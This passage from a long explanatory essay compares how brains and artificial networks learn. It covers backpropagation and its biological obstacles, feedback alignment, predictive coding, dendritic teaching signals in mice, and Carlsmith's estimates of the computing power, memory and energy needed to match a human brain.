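Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, so that h = 0.5 and y = 1. If the correct output is 1.4, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update goes as follows:

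1. Change w₂ by learning rate × error × h = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.
2. Calculate the hidden unit's own error, which is the output error × w₂ × the slope of the logistic function. The slope is h(1 − h) = 0.25, so the hidden error is 0.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.2.
3. Change w₁ by learning rate × hidden error × x = 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1.

The new weights, 0.1 and 2.1, give an output of about 1.10, which is closer to 1.4. The table compares this network with one in which w₂ is −2 and the correct output is −0.6, so the error is again 0.4.

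| | w₂ = 2 | w₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden activity h | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in w₂ | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Hidden error | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Change in w₁ | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The input, the hidden activity and the output error are the same in both networks, but w₁ has to change in opposite directions, because a more active hidden unit raises the output of one network and lowers that of the other. Nothing at the first connection distinguishes the two cases, whereas a computer can tell them apart by reading w₂ from memory.

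### Why brains seem unable to do this

In 1989, Francis Crick noted that backpropagation seems to require information to travel rapidly back along each axon from its synapses (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016, *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*). Axons do carry chemicals backwards, but orders of magnitude more slowly than neural activity travels forwards. The theorist Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem.

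A separate set of return connections could carry the errors instead, but each would need the same strength as the forward connection it mirrors. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) reports that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. Even where both connections exist, something would have to keep their strengths equal.

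According to Whittington and Bogacz, the main objection has historically been that the error is not available at the synapse. Biological synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join. In an artificial network, a separate procedure computes the errors and applies the changes.

Spikes cause another problem. Calculating a hidden unit's error involves multiplying by the slope of the unit's output, but a neuron either fires or does not, so a graph of its output against its input is a step. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, and multiplying by zero would erase the error. Engineers who train spiking networks in software get round this by substituting the slope of a smooth curve, so this objection is less serious than the others.

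Learning from errors also poses a timing problem. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error becomes available only after activity has passed through the whole network. By then the neurons may be responding to something else. A computer avoids this problem by storing the earlier activity until the error is available.

### What changes a synapse

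Hebbian learning, which Eugenio used for strings of letters, comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal about the brain. In its simplest form, the change in a connection's strength is learning rate × sending activity × receiving activity. Networks that follow rules of this kind can store memories and recall them from fragments, or arrange themselves into maps in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar inputs. But the basic rule does not use the error. In the example above, it would raise w₁ by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both networks, although w₁ needs to decrease in one of them.

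The order of spikes also matters at many synapses. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires shortly after. Whittington and Bogacz explain how this could help with credit assignment. When the receiving neuron's firing rate is rising, more of its spikes come after any given incoming spike than before it, so the synapse strengthens on average, and it weakens when the rate is falling. If feedback gradually pushes a neuron's activity towards the correct value, the synapse changes in the right direction without a separate error signal. The scheme still needs a signal that the correct value is present, since otherwise every rise and fall in activity would cause learning.

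Spike-timing rules work over tens of milliseconds, but animals often learn about events that are seconds apart. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described a slower process in the mouse hippocampus, which they called behavioural-timescale plasticity. Neurons there sometimes produce a plateau potential, a large rise in voltage that lasts far longer than a spike. The plateau strengthens synapses that were active up to a few seconds earlier or later, even if those synapses had not helped the neuron to fire. A single plateau can make a neuron respond at a particular place on the animal's track, whereas gradient descent usually makes many small changes to a network.

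Chemical signals in the brain provide information about success. Dopamine neurons typically fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Because the reward may come well after the activity that led to it, theorists suppose that an active synapse keeps a temporary chemical mark, called an eligibility trace, which dopamine can later turn into a lasting change.

*An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (2025) shows how this might work in a songbird. It uses a computer model of a single neuron, based on a complete anatomical reconstruction. A timing input, which indicates the current moment in the song, arrives on small knobs called spines, and an input carrying information about a random variation in the singing arrives on the shaft of the dendrite. If the variation input follows the timing input by about 15 milliseconds, the voltage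 it causes spreads into the spine and unblocks the NMDA receptors there. Calcium then enters the spine and marks that synapse with an eligibility trace. If the variation improved the song, dopamine then strengthens the marked synapses.

A large network would learn slowly from dopamine alone. Suppose 10,000 neurons vary at random and contribute equally to a reward. Each neuron's variation accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, so it takes on the order of 10,000 trials to separate its effect from the others. With 100 neurons, about 100 trials would be enough. According to Lillicrap and colleagues, learning from a single shared signal slows down so much in large networks because uncertainty about each neuron's effect grows with the number of neurons.

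The dopamine signal may be less uniform than this calculation assumes. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) describes mice that passed through different strategies as they learned a task. Their dopamine signals reflected the associations between stimulus and choice in each mouse's current strategy, and artificially changing the signals altered each mouse's behaviour. A deep network trained with several different dopamine-like signals reproduced the range of paths the mice took. Dopamine may therefore carry more specific instructions than a single score, though still far less specific than a separate error for every neuron.

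### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found a simple way around the weight transport problem. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends the output error back through fixed random connections that need not match the forward ones. In a network with one hidden unit, a fixed random number b replaces w₂ in the calculation of the hidden error.

This ought to fail when b and w₂ have opposite signs, because the first weight then changes in the wrong direction. The table shows such a case in a network without the logistic function, where y = w₁w₂x. The input is 1, the correct output is 2, b is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

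| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.48 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.74 | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.93 | 1.67 |

At first the output gets worse, but the feedback makes w₁ grow, which makes the hidden unit more active. The change in w₂ is proportional to the error multiplied by that activity, so w₂ rises until it has the same sign as b. The feedback is then useful, although b never changed. In larger networks, the forward weights also come to align partly with the random feedback.

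Feedback alignment misclassified 2.1 per cent of test images of handwritten digits, and backpropagation misclassified 2.4 per cent. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections at random, feedback alignment still misclassified only 2.4 per cent. The method also worked in a network with three hidden layers of units that fired at random, in which forward and feedback signals ran at the same time.

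Performance on digits is a weak guide to harder tasks. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that feedback alignment did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, notes that networks come closer to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet if each feedback connection has the same sign as its forward partner. Matching signs is a looser requirement than matching strengths, but it still makes feedback connections depend on forward ones, which feedback alignment was meant to avoid.

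In the example, w₂ can also change from negative to positive, which a real synapse would not normally do, because most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit them all. According to Etter, artificial networks with this restriction can still learn well if their inhibitory units keep the excitatory signals balanced.

### Predictive coding

In a *predictive coding* network, each neuron that represents something has a partner that signals an error, the difference between the neuron's activity and what the previous layer predicts. During learning, feedback holds the output at its correct value, and the other neurons adjust their activity to minimise the errors before the weights change. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity on one side of the connection and the error on the other, both available locally.

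Whittington and Bogacz emphasise that such a network can approximate backpropagation, but Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that it works better when it does not. If the neurons settle fully before any weights change, they reach roughly the activity that the network should have after learning, which Song and colleagues call the *prospective configuration*. The weights then change to make that activity permanent.

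Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell. Suppose one hidden neuron connects the sight to both expectations, all three weights are 1, and the input is 1. Both predictions start at 1, but the correct value for the sound is now 0.

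Backpropagation finds an error only in the sound, so it reduces the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound and the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron. The second change also weakens the smell. In a predictive coding network, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3, a compromise among the sight, the absent sound and the present smell. At that level it predicts the smell too weakly, which creates a positive error there, so the weight to the smell increases. With learning rates of 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.3 for predictive coding, one update gives these predictions:

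| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The two methods reduce the false expectation by a similar amount, but backpropagation does more than twice as much damage to the correct one.

In simulations, the advantage grew with the number of layers. Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer network, forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing images, and did better when the meaning of the outputs changed during training. Many of these tests updated the weights after every example, as an animal presumably must. Engineers usually average the updates over a batch of examples, which removes much of the erratic change that puts backpropagation at a disadvantage.

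Prospective configuration also reproduced a result from an experiment in which people learned to resist a push in one direction when the background was blue and in the other direction when it was red. When the "blue" push came with a red background, they adjusted their response to the blue background as well. Backpropagation does not change the weights from a network's "blue" unit, because that unit is inactive when the background is red. In a predictive coding network, the push activates the unit, so its weights can change. The result is only suggestive evidence for predictive coding, because earlier statistical models that infer a hidden context also explain the behaviour.

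The method's main drawback is that it is slow, because the neurons have to settle before each weight change. Newer versions reduce the delay by changing the weights at every step of the settling. Predictions also take longer, because signals have to pass through error neurons on their way from layer to layer. The simulations started with equal forward and backward weights, and the learning rule kept them equal. The anatomy is also doubtful, because Whittington and Bogacz know of no evidence that each cortical neuron is paired with its own error neuron.

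### Errors carried in dendrites

Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that dendrites are essential for powerful local learning, because one part of a neuron can hold its activity while another holds information about its error. A synapse then has access to both, so the neuron does not necessarily need a separate partner to carry the error.

In a model by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, a teaching signal reaches only the cell body, and the dendrite learns to predict what the cell body will do. Each synapse on the dendrite changes in proportion to the difference between the cell body's activity and the dendrite's prediction, multiplied by the synapse's incoming activity. Once the prediction is right, the difference disappears and the neuron no longer needs the teaching signal. This rule works well if every neuron receives a teaching signal, but it does not explain where neurons deep inside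 the brain would get one.

In 2018, João Sacramento and colleagues proposed a way for neurons in the cortex to compute errors. In their model, the apical dendrite of a pyramidal neuron receives a signal from the next area of cortex and an imitation of that signal from nearby inhibitory neurons. The two cancel when the network makes no mistake. When a teaching signal changes activity in the next area, the imitation no longer matches, and the voltage left in the dendrite acts as the error. The model misclassified 1.96 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with about 1.7 per cent for a predictive coding network.

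The weakness of this scheme is that the cancellation has to be very accurate. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, tested how well the scheme works with several areas in a row. They had each model imitate a randomly wired network of the same depth. Two models that construct errors in dendrites did much worse than backpropagation once errors had to cross more than two areas. In at least one of them, the cause was imperfect inhibition, which left false errors in the dendrites.

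Max and colleagues' own model again uses separate error neurons, but doesn't pair them strictly one-to-one with other neurons. One population of pyramidal neurons carries representations through the areas in one direction, and another carries errors in the opposite direction. Connections between the two populations match only loosely. The model performed as well as backpropagation at every depth tested, up to five areas. With five areas, however, training only the last three areas of an ordinary network worked about as well, so the hardest test did not show useful learning across all five.

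The model also relies on some simplifications. Its error neurons can have negative outputs, but firing rates cannot be negative. The simulation also copies the feedback weights from the forward ones, with some noise, instead of learning them. A local rule could learn them, but Max and colleagues left it out to save computation.

None of these methods has matched backpropagation at the scale of modern AI. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural models, finds that the largest systems still depend on backpropagation or closely related methods. This is partly because ordinary AI chips are built for large batches of uniform arithmetic and handle scattered local updates inefficiently. The alternatives show that a brain could solve credit assignment in a biologically plausible way, but not that it uses any of them.

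### Teaching signals in living mice

To find out, an experimenter has to know which neurons should change, and in most tasks nobody does. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they decided this themselves. The team, from Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, in each of six mice. They randomly divided each animal's chosen neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−.

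A microscope measured the neurons' activity, and a computer used the measurements to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. P+ activity turned the pattern towards horizontal, and P− activity turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received sugar water. Over two weeks of training the mice succeeded more often, mainly because the P− neurons grew less active while the P+ neurons kept their activity.

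Francioni and colleagues recorded calcium signals from two places in each neuron, one near the cell body and one further up the apical dendrite. The two signals usually rose together, but in varying proportions. For each neuron, the team fitted a line predicting the size of the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body. They called a dendritic signal amplified if it was above the line and attenuated if it was below.

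When the pattern moved towards the target, P+ dendrites were relatively amplified and P− dendrites relatively attenuated, and the reverse happened when it moved away. All six mice showed this difference. A single reward signal sent to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way, so the result is good evidence of signals tailored to each neuron's role. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. In an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences article about it, Harnett contrasts these signals with reward chemicals, where "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

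In other mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice did not learn the task. This suggests that activity in the dendrites is necessary for learning. It is weaker evidence that the error signals themselves are necessary, because the treatment also made the neurons less active overall.

The experiment does not establish that brains use backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues think their data are also compatible with target propagation, which sends back desired activities instead of errors. They did not measure changes in synapses, so the signals might help to control current behaviour without causing learning. They also do not know where the signals come from. The chosen neurons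 controlled the screen directly, like the last layer of an artificial network, so the experiment does not test whether errors can travel back through several stages.

The effects were also modest. A classifier could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials 63 per cent of the time using the dendritic measure, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could tell successful from unsuccessful trials 57 per cent of the time using data from the two seconds before the outcome.

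Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of signal in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts after hearing a tone, then moved both spouts to one side. A mouse that aimed for the right-hand spout now often hit the left one. The mice corrected about half of these mistakes with a second lick. Some apical dendrites in a part of the cortex that plans movement were strongly active when the mouse corrected itself, but not when it gave up. The cell bodies did not show this difference.

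The dendritic activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick reached the spout, so it came too late to have caused the correction. It could help the mouse learn for next time, but Scheib and colleagues did not test this by interfering with the activity. They recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so they could not compare the two within a single neuron.

If each neuron does receive its own teaching signal, the signal still has to reach the right synapses. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, calculated exactly what a synapse on a branching dendrite would need. The ideal change is a product of two factors. One depends only on conditions at the synapse, such as the incoming activity and the local voltage. The other is the error at that point on the dendrite, which equals the error at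 the cell body multiplied by a gain for each step along the path:

gain = conductance of the connection / total conductance of the next compartment

If a branch connects with a conductance of 1 to a second branch whose total conductance is 2, the gain is 1/2 = 0.5. If the second branch connects, also with a conductance of 1, to a cell body whose total conductance is 5, the gain is 1/5 = 0.2. An error of 0.4 at the cell body then becomes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04 at the first branch. Inhibition that raises the second branch's total conductance from 2 to 4 would halve the error at the first branch to 0.02, so inhibitory neurons could control how strongly different branches learn.

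Safaai and colleagues then trained simulated networks with less precise feedback, much of it a single average sent to every branch. Accuracy on three image tasks was 5 to 6 percentage points lower than with backpropagation. When each neuron instead sent its own error unchanged to all of its branches, accuracy came close to that of backpropagation. Each neuron might therefore need only one tailored signal, roughly what the mouse recordings suggest, rather than a separate error for every branch. But the simulation supplied each neuron's correct error, which is the hardest thing for a brain to obtain.

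### Amounts of data and continued learning

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of data, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

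The comparison is not entirely fair, because a large language model also learns many languages, programming, law and medicine, which no 13-year-old knows. BabyLM's entrants have trained models that handle much of English grammar after 100 million words, though the models usually go through the text many times. The trillions of words seem to matter more for breadth of knowledge and reasoning than for basic grammar.

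Children also have other sources of information. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that by age four, a child has received more raw data through the eyes than a large language model receives as text. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently, so the quantity of visual data cannot explain the difference by itself. Children can also act, ask questions and observe the results, while a model in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, receives text that does not depend on anything it does.

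Networks and brains also differ in when they learn. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it. The model can use new information from a conversation while that information remains in its input, but its weights do not change unless the developers train it again. A brain's synapses keep changing throughout life, with no division between training and use.

Developers keep weights fixed partly to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned before. The transistor circuit described earlier had this problem when Dillavou and colleagues trained it on two tasks in turn. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. Brains may do something similar when the hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. Prospective configuration would help by protecting correct predictions while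 a network learns from a mistake, but nobody has shown that it lets a large language model learn continuously.

### What the genome supplies

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour depends on brain wiring that evolution has already shaped. Spiders hunt without being taught, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. These animals have no time to learn such skills from thousands of examples.

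The genome cannot contain a complete wiring diagram, however. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Specifying one target among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need

10^11 × 10^3 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

or about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador concludes that genes specify rules for wiring, such as which types of cell should connect, and that development applies the same rules over and over. He calls this limit a "genomic bottleneck" and suggests that it may help animals by favouring general rules over details.

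This supports Turing's view that fairly simple genes could specify the infant's cortex, but not his view that the cortex starts out unorganised, because a network that grows by inherited rules is not random. Self-organisation is still an important part of that growth. Growing axons follow chemical signals, and before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help refine the brain's visual connections. Natural selection has favoured local interactions that produce a working brain without a plan listing each connection.

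Evolution also provided much of the brain's objective. Hunger, pain and the response of dopamine neurons to food make some outcomes count as better than others before an animal has learned anything. Of the five elements of design, the brain inherits its material, its rules for wiring, its rules for changing synapses and much of its objective, while the environment supplies the data. So although no person designed the brain, it is poor evidence that a blank network could organise itself into a mind.

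Artificial networks usually start with random weights, so their training has to do more than a child's learning does. Zador compares this training to evolution and individual learning combined. On this view, comparing the trillions of words in pretraining with the millions that a child hears is misleading, because the child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. It might be better to compare the child's learning with what a model learns after pretraining, when it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input.

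The analogy has limits, because pretraining passes on far more detail than a genome could. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights stores about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of human DNA. Those weights contain vocabulary, facts and quotations, which no child inherits. Evolution also produced the brain's structure and learning rules, whereas engineers choose a network's architecture and training method before pretraining begins.

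## How much transistor hardware would match a brain

Whatever its learning method, a machine would need enough computing power and memory to do a brain's work. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing power that might take. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform the brain's mental tasks, assuming suitable software and plenty of memory. The minimum could be much lower, because the brain may not perform those tasks in the most efficient way.

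### Four kinds of estimate

Carlsmith considers four methods:

- The *mechanistic* method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. It gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a range that Carlsmith finds plausible.
- The *functional* method starts from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec, for example, estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations a second, and the whole brain's 10^14. Carlsmith gives such figures less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical.
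- The *limit* method works out the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this limit, though he does not consider the method airtight.
- The *communication* method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. One such estimate gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check it closely.

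The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts could therefore erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more FLOPs a second than that. Anders Sandberg's version of the calculation, which Carlsmith cites, gives about 2 × 10^22.

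Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his own judgement, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### Counting spikes at synapses

The simplest mechanistic estimate multiplies three numbers:

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

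The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith uses a rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, far lower than many earlier estimates, which went up to about 100. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

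A spike's effect might cost only one FLOP, the addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's higher figure of 100 leaves room for details such as the way the current at a synapse rises and fades. The two ends of the range are then

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

These agree with the range he reports. A model of the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not it fires. The amount of computation this takes depends heavily on the model.

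| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function of an artificial unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for ion channels | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| The detailed model that this network copied | perhaps 10^10 | 1 ms | 10^24 |

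Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations more detailed than the brain's tasks probably require, so his estimate here also goes no higher than 10^17. Learning adds little computation on most of the theories he reviews. If the brain uses something like backpropagation, for example, learning roughly doubles the total, because sending errors backwards takes about as much computation as sending signals forwards.

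### Why a deep network for every neuron costs so much more

The figure of 10^21 comes from giving every neuron in the brain its own copy of the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one cell. In the first layer, each of 128 units combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network repeats the whole calculation every millisecond, so one neuron costs

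2 × 9.2 million × 1,000 = 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s

and 10^11 neurons cost 1.8 × 10^21. Carlsmith gives about 2 × 10^21 in his text and rounds to 10^21 in his table.

For a neuron with 1,278 inputs that each receive one spike a second, the synapse method's lowest estimate is 1,278 FLOP/s, about 14 million times less than the network needs. A factor of 1,000 comes from the network recalculating everything each millisecond, even when no spike has arrived. Another factor of about 9,000 comes from its first layer, which multiplies and adds each input 4,480 times per update, whereas the synapse method adds it once. The later layers account for the remaining factor of 1.6.

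Carlsmith gives the higher figure little weight. It rested on a single study, unpublished at the time, and the network predicted voltages and spikes more precisely than the brain's tasks may require. He also thought a smaller network might do as well, and the ELM neuron of Spieler and colleagues, which has 8,104 adjustable values, has since done so. If each value takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a neuron needs 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s and a brain about 1.6 × 10^18. That is still above Carlsmith's range, but a thousand times less than the estimate from the deep networks, which predict the same cell about equally well. Most of the 10^21 FLOP/s therefore came from the choice of network and isn't evidence of how much the neuron computes.

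### Chips and clusters

Nvidia's B200, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second and draws about 1,000 watts. Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit precision would be enough for signals at synapses. The table shows how many B200s each estimate would require.

| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | B200 chips at full speed | Power of the chips | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
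|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.002 | 2 watts | one-ninth |
| 10^15 | 0.2 | 220 watts | 11 times |
| 10^17 | 22 | 22 kilowatts | 1,100 times |
| 10^21 | 220,000 | 220 megawatts | 11 million times |

The largest projects could reach even the figure in the last row. Several AI companies planned data centres of about one gigawatt for 2026. At 2,000 watts per chip, which allows for cooling and networking, such a site could run 500,000 B200s with a combined top speed of about 2 × 10^21 operations a second. Nvidia lists a top speed of 5 × 10^16 operations a second for Rubin, its main new AI chip of 2026, though at four-bit precision.

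The brain runs on about 20 watts, but how its energy efficiency compares with a chip's is very uncertain, because nobody knows how many FLOP/s its activity is equivalent to. It could be slightly less efficient than a modern chip or millions of times more efficient. On Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would be about 11 times as efficient as a B200 running at full speed, which real programs rarely reach.

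### Memory

Carlsmith assumes plenty of memory, which leaves out a large part of the hardware. If each synapse takes one byte, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A B200 has about 192 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses alone would take roughly 520 to 5,200 of these chips, although a fifth of one chip could supply 10^15 FLOP/s. Together the chips would draw 0.5 to 5 megawatts.

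A person's knowledge may need much less storage than this. Hillis estimated in 1988 that what a person learns amounts to about 10^9 bits, give or take a factor of 100. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reached a similar figure in 1986 from tests of how much people remember of what they read and see. People retained about 2 bits a second, which comes to 3 × 10^9 bits over 70 years of 16-hour days.

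Today's models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At four bits per weight, that is 4 × 10^12 bits, or 4,000 times Hillis's central estimate of 10^9 and 40 times his upper limit of 10^11. But a model's storage size doesn't measure how much it knows. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in 2024 that well-trained language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, Hillis's 10^9 bits would fit in a model with 500 million weights.

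Synapses could hold much more than Hillis's figure. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives about 5 × 10^14 bits using the lower estimate of the number of synapses. The two figures are compatible because memory tests measure what people can show they know, while synapses also support skills such as seeing and walking, and may store the same information many times over. A machine with a person's knowledge might therefore need far less memory than a copy of the brain.

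### Where a digital machine's energy goes

Most computers keep memory and processor apart, and moving data between them often takes more energy than the arithmetic. In 2014, Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, published typical figures of about 4 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit numbers and about 640 picojoules for fetching one from main memory. Later chips use less energy for both, but a large gap remains.

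Data movement also limits speed. A language model with 70 billion eight-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes, and the chip has to read every weight to produce each token for a single user. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most 114 tokens a second for that user. At two FLOPs per weight, that is 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or less than half a per cent of what the chip's processors can do. Companies reduce this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them.

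A synapse avoids this problem because it stores its strength where it acts on the signal. It also uses relatively little energy when no spike arrives. *Neuromorphic* computers imitate both features by placing memory next to small processors that work mainly when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, built in 2024, can simulate up to 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses using at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, which followed in 2025, has over 2 billion neurons and about 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts.

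These machines come much closer to a brain in number of neurons than in number of connections. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 in a human brain. Researchers have found no general way to train such machines that matches backpropagation on ordinary chips, so the most capable AI systems do not run on them.

### Simulating a mouse's cortex

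*One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a much more detailed simulation, which a Japanese and American team ran on Fugaku, an ordinary supercomputer with 158,976 computing nodes. It models the whole cortex of a mouse, with 86 brain regions, 26 billion synapses and between 9 and 10 million neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire that the simulation divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Simulating one second of activity took up to 32 seconds, which is fast for such a detailed model.

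Fugaku can perform 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so in 32 seconds it could perform at most 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 1.6 × 10^12 for each of 9 million neurons. At that rate, a real-time simulation of 10^11 neurons would need 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP/s, about 160 million times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks. The simulation actually used fewer FLOPs, because programs do not use a supercomputer's full speed. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, so it uses about a billion joules in 32 seconds, while a human brain uses 20 joules in a second.

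The model leaves out plasticity, so it cannot learn. It also lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators such as dopamine. Arkhipov says the results suggest that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, but he cautions that a simulation that runs at this scale can still be incomplete or wrong.

Less detailed simulations are approaching human size. By March 2026 Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany was preparing to use the supercomputer JUPITER to simulate 20 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* identifies memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains, ahead of processing speed.

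Simulating as many neurons as an animal has is not enough to reproduce its behaviour. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. But Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model had yet captured even half of what its nervous system does. More recent models reproduce particular behaviours.

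*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation. Computing power clearly does not limit a model of only 302 neurons. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes. The maps are also expensive. Their cost has fallen from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may approach $1 by 2030, but mapping a human brain at that price would still cost about $86 billion.

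### Whether hardware limits rule out general intelligence

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued that they do. Dettmers, who develops methods for running AI models on less hardware, had estimated in 2015 that the brain performs about 10^21 FLOP/s. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* makes a different argument, about the resources needed for further progress.

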